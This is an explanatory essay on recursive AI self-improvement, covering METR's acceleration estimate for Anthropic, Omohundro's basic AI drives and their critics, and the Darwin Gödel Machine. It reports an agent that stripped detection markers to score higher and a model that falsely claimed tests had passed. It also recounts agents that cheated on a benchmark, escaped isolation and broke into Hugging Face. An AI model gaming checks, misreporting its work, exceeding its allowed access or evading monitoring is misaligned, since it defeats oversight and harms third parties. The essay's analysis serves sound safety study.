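Code and completed tasks are inputs to research, but compounding depends on how fast the models themselves improve. The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work but did not pay them.

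METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is an index of combined benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's models have gained 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

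Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current increase in the speed of progress. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

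Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say which findings depended on the removed evidence but couldn't publish the evidence itself. METR also cautions that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to interpret it. The public figures alone support the claim that progress has sped up, but they don't show precisely how much it has sped up or how much of the speedup is due to AI.

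A one-time change in method could also look like acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up, and that two straight lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for models that reason at length before they answer. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's earlier period, so their arrival alone can't explain why progress has been faster since that period. Another one-time change could explain it, though, and progress would then settle at a new constant speed.

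Even if AI caused the whole doubling, r may not be above 1. In Eth and Davidson's model, the growth rate of software is r times the growth rate of total research effort. If AI assistance makes research effort grow twice as fast, software also improves twice as fast, whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. As in the repeated swap test, METR could show compounding in a laboratory only by finding that better models keep increasing the speed-up, after accounting for extra staff and chips.

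Some forecasters go much further than METR. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes another forecast of nearly full automation at Anthropic by the end of 2027. These forecasts assume that a trend about a year old will continue through the stage of research where models are weakest. Still, recent errors have been underestimates. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

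### Thresholds and incentives

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI development, which either observed or expected acceleration can meet. In August 2026, the company publicly reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less definite in an unpublished version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

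METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence that progress has already sped up.

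AI companies also have a commercial interest in these claims. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June essay while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product might soon build its own successor. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI had set and defined the goal itself, taken the measurements and judged the result.

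In that announcement, OpenAI reported 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day. The figure measures how long the agents run, not how much they discover, as Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as a full workday. The figure is easy to misread as a measure of output, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output from agents for every day of human work.

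Companies also have incentives to understate their acceleration. Anthropic's public statement in August made its acceleration sound smaller than its private estimate did, and a company may prefer to stay below a threshold that brings new obligations. Anthropic also had a competitive reason to hide the evidence that METR found most convincing. When OpenAI published its figures in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The companies' numbers are therefore hard to dismiss as advertising, though they may still be wrong. METR's estimate deserves more weight than the companies' figures because METR chose its methods and published the results that weakened its case.

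### A very large seed

When the loop that now seems to be speeding up began, Anthropic already had trained models, skilled researchers, large data centers, and software that people had written over several years. Its lines of code per engineer still stayed flat from 2021 through 2024, though it had its own language models for part of that time. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it. If a laboratory got so little visible help from early language models, a simple program with no trained model would have much further to go before it could speed up its own development.

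The seed could get smaller over time. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every six months. If that trend continued for five years, the same performance would take about a thousandth of the computation, and a small group could start with abilities that only the largest companies can afford today. The script that started the loop might then be short and run on a fairly modest computer, but it would rely on training methods, and probably on trained models, that large organizations had spent years developing.

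## Does a self-improving program become dangerous?

Compounding self-improvement would make a system more capable, but a capable system does serious harm only if it pursues something harmful and people fail to stop it. There is a well-known argument for expecting harm even if nobody gives the system a harmful goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated it with a robot built only to play good chess.

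### The basic AI drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, described tendencies that almost any capable goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract them. The argument has four steps:

1. The system has a goal and takes the actions it expects to achieve that goal best.
2. It can predict the effects of changing its own code, losing power or gaining resources.
3. For almost any goal, better algorithms, continued operation and more resources make success more likely, while a change of goal makes it less likely.
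4. The system therefore has reason to improve itself, stay switched on, gather resources and protect its goal.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) applies this to the chess robot. The robot has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play when it is off, and to break into other machines, because more computers would help it play better. Self-improvement is especially valuable because a better algorithm would improve every later game. But a careless edit that altered the robot's goal would affect everything it did afterwards, so it has reason to study itself closely first. Omohundro warned that without careful design the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Forbidding it to edit its own code wouldn't help much, because it could build another system to do the forbidden work.

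The first step fails for many programs. In the bare self-improvement loop, the goal exists only in the evaluator. The loop might edit a sorting routine that contains no information about its score or an off switch. A chess program that searches only legal moves can't resist a shutdown, because no legal move would do that. An agent built on a language model comes closer to Omohundro's description because it can reason about obstacles and resources, but its goal may last only as long as one task.

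Omohundro expected self-improvement to make goals more consistent. An agent that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until it ran out of money. An agent that removed every such weakness would act as if it maximized a single measure of value, which economists call expected utility. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also assumes agents of this kind but doubts that optimization would eliminate all other kinds. A self-improvement loop that scores only programming problems, for example, does little to make an agent's preferences about anything else consistent.

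Tarsney accepts much of the third step. If one option leaves nine outcomes open, another leaves only a tenth, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the first option has a 90% chance of including that favorite. Real choices are rarely so clear, because options such as money and political influence each make some things possible that the other doesn't, and which is more useful depends on the goal. Tarsney proves that no general measure of power can rank every pair of options, so the argument often can't predict what an agent will do. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could bring about its favorite, whatever that was.

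In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to the last step. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful doesn't show that an agent will pursue it. The claim that an agent will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

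Language models seem to understand that goals have limits. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This result is a good reply to the fear that a machine will take every instruction literally. But a model's answer to an ethical question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task when cheating would raise its score.

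The drives can also conflict with one another. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI threatens the original in the same way that a superhuman AI threatens people. A successor may have different goals. Editing its own code carries the same risk for an AI, because the edited version would want to keep its new goals. Fallenstein and Soares studied a similar problem of trust. But an AI could begin with changes unlikely to affect its goals, such as a better search tool. Developers can also order improvements whether or not the AI has any reason to make them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the surrounding program prompts each agent to modify a copy of itself.

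### How a loop can lose its intended goal

A self-improvement loop keeps changes that score well, even if they defeat the purpose of the score. Omohundro considered a chess robot whose goal was to maximize the number in its win counter. The robot could ignore chess and increase the number directly. His remedy was to state the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. The loop can't fully adopt this remedy because its evaluator must rely on a measurement, such as a test result or a log.

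Thorstad describes a simple case of this failure, in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A correct score can also produce the wrong goal. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. During training, the two goals had led to much the same behavior, so the score didn't show which one the agent had learned.

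A long search is likely to find even rare ways to fool the evaluator. If one change in a hundred fools it, a run of 150 changes has about a 78% chance of including at least one. A loop that favors high scores will then tend to build on that change.

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and result instead of using a tool when its input was very long. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it hadn't run any of them. Zhang and colleagues used their self-improvement loop to look for a scaffold that would prevent these false reports.

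The experiment ran for 150 rounds, and each new agent was scored on three programming problems. The scaffold inserted special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model wrote these markers itself, it was only imitating tool use. An agent could earn up to two points, one for avoiding such imitations and one for really using tools throughout.

| Agent | Score | What its scaffold did |
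|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.67 | Removed imaginary tool use from the model's text when no tool had run |
| 114 | 2.00 | Stopped writing the markers |

Agent 114 reached the perfect score after only two modifications, but it hadn't solved the problem. The edit removed the markers that the detector looked for, although the instructions had told the agent not to change them, and the model could still invent results. The edit looks like routine tidying, and according to a comment in the code, it replaces text markers with a more structured format. It's hard to tell whether the model meant to cheat, but the score would have been the same either way. A loop that kept only its highest-scoring program would have discarded agent 96, which was more honest.

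Zhang and colleagues had hidden the code that checked for false reports, and found that cheating was more common when agents could see that code. The experiment was small and did no harm. But it repeats what happened in EURISKO when a heuristic assigned itself credit for other heuristics' discoveries, this time with a model that can read and rewrite ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark doesn't measure safety, a self-improvement loop could make a system less safe from one generation to the next.

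When a loop trains the model, the unwanted change may be in the weights, which nobody can read the way they can read a scaffold. Screening the training data might not prevent such a change, because data that looks harmless could still make a model misaligned.

These errors are more serious if, as Omohundro argues, a system will protect its goal. It would protect a mistaken goal too, and may resist correction once it is capable enough. Some people hope that developers could overcome this resistance by making such an AI falsely believe that it already wants a good future, so that it rewrites itself to match. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls the idea foolish. It argues that turning completely alien goals into good ones may be about as hard as building a well-aligned AI from scratch, and that an AI able to do it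 would probably notice the deception.

This assumes that selection has made the goals completely alien, which Thorstad doubts. He argues that the agents with buckets and keys were very simple, and that models trained on a vast range of human writing should misunderstand their goals less often and less badly. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports a more limited worry, that a model can understand an instruction well enough to follow it and still produce a change that violates the instruction.

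### Danger without self-improvement

People can build a dangerous AI without any self-improvement loop. Salib allows for this, and Soares and Bensinger now think an AI might become dangerous before it has improved itself much. Ordinary training can already produce a model that finds security flaws or works for days without help, and a short scaffold lets it act. Such a model could do the same damage whether or not it helped design itself.

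A program can improve a great deal without becoming dangerous. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess but could not affect anything beyond the board. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behavior in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. Those agents worked only on coding problems, in a restricted environment, with a model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a similar program would behave with a stronger model and more access.

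Self-improvement can make both kinds of system harder to control. A rapidly improving system might become dangerous between two safety tests, or after so many rewrites that its developers no longer understand its code. In either case, people would be less likely to notice a bad goal in time.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had turned off the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test was supposed to be isolated from the internet. A later technical report by OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

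| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. |
| June 26 | Agents in a security test gain administrator access to the store. |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds the intrusion and takes the store offline. |
| July 7 | Security tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
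| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to the attack the next day. |

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face eventually detected and contained the attack on its own systems.

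The agents were trying to do well on the test. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behavior between July 7 and 13 without payment from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task. They then wrongly worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how to fool the scorer.

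The known damage was limited. The agents obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models. Experts disagreed about whether the agents had "gone rogue". The security researcher Alan Woodward said they had not, because they did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, thought the term fitted if it meant going far beyond what OpenAI intended. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the incident the first real case of a loss of control.

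The incident is good evidence for part of Omohundro's argument. In pursuing a narrow goal, the agents acquired credentials, internet access and control of other people's computers, though nobody had asked them to. Self-protection was less evident, and some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. The incident does not refute Thorstad, because the agents pursued power only as far as it seemed to help them pass a test. But it does show that a model's moral understanding may not restrain it, since models of this generation can surely explain why breaking into another company is wrong.

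OpenAI later found that its agents could become over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of its public products. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but an agent in a self-improvement loop may be free to rewrite those instructions, and they could disappear if removing them raised the score.

### Did self-improvement play a part?

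OpenAI blames the incident on impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned work. It doesn't describe the incident as self-improvement. OpenAI had trained the models itself, including the unreleased research model behind most of the activity. The agents did improve their methods by sharing what they learned, like the programs in Veedrac's story that began to keep a common record. But there is no evidence that the agents changed their weights or built a more capable successor.

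Selection for a score did play a part, through OpenAI's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing its code. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the reward it received made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The models also learned to probe the computers around them when the expected tools didn't work. The Darwin Gödel Machine came to favor agent 114 in the same way, but in OpenAI's case people ran the loop and the model was far more capable.

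One report suggests a closer connection between self-improvement and danger. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) cites a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff had found notes in which an AI explained how future versions could get around security measures. It was unclear whether either model in the Hugging Face attack had written them. If the story is right, an AI was passing knowledge to its successors, but advice on avoiding security wouldn't by itself make them better at designing AI.

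### The case for continuing the research

The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who helped to create the Darwin Gödel Machine, takes these risks seriously but still works on self-improving AI. He gives three reasons in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. First, superintelligence could cure diseases and end poverty, and he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. Second, he considers self-improving AI inevitable, so he thinks people who care about safety should help to build it. Third, the same methods can make AI safer by automatically finding a model's weaknesses.

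Clune discloses a financial interest in the answer. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which, according to Schlak, raised more than $650 million within a few months. He told Schlak that there is about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

Clune's first two reasons partly weaken each other. If self-improving AI is inevitable, its benefits will probably arrive whether or not Clune works on it. One company can still affect when it arrives and how safe it is. An earlier arrival would save lives if it brought earlier cures, but it would also leave less time for safety research. Inevitability is therefore a better reason to work on safety than to speed up self-improvement, though the two are hard to separate if safety researchers need real systems to study.

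The precautions in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments were sensible. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits and little network access, and they could change only their own code and test programs. The researchers monitored the agents, kept a record of every version and didn't use them for real work. Zhang and colleagues are confident that the experiments were never unsafe, which they attribute partly to the limits of the models available at the time, but they say that larger versions could be. The Hugging Face incident supports their caution, because OpenAI's agents also started in an environment meant to isolate them. Anyone who repeats such experiments with the strongest models of late 2026 will need better isolation and someone who stops the run when an alarm goes off.

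Clune's third reason is the easiest to test. Rainbow Teaming, one of the methods he cites, generates many different prompts that make a model misbehave, which gives developers specific faults to fix. The experiment on false tool reports was also an attempt to use self-improvement for safety. It produced one scaffold that reduced the problem and another that hid it but received a higher score.
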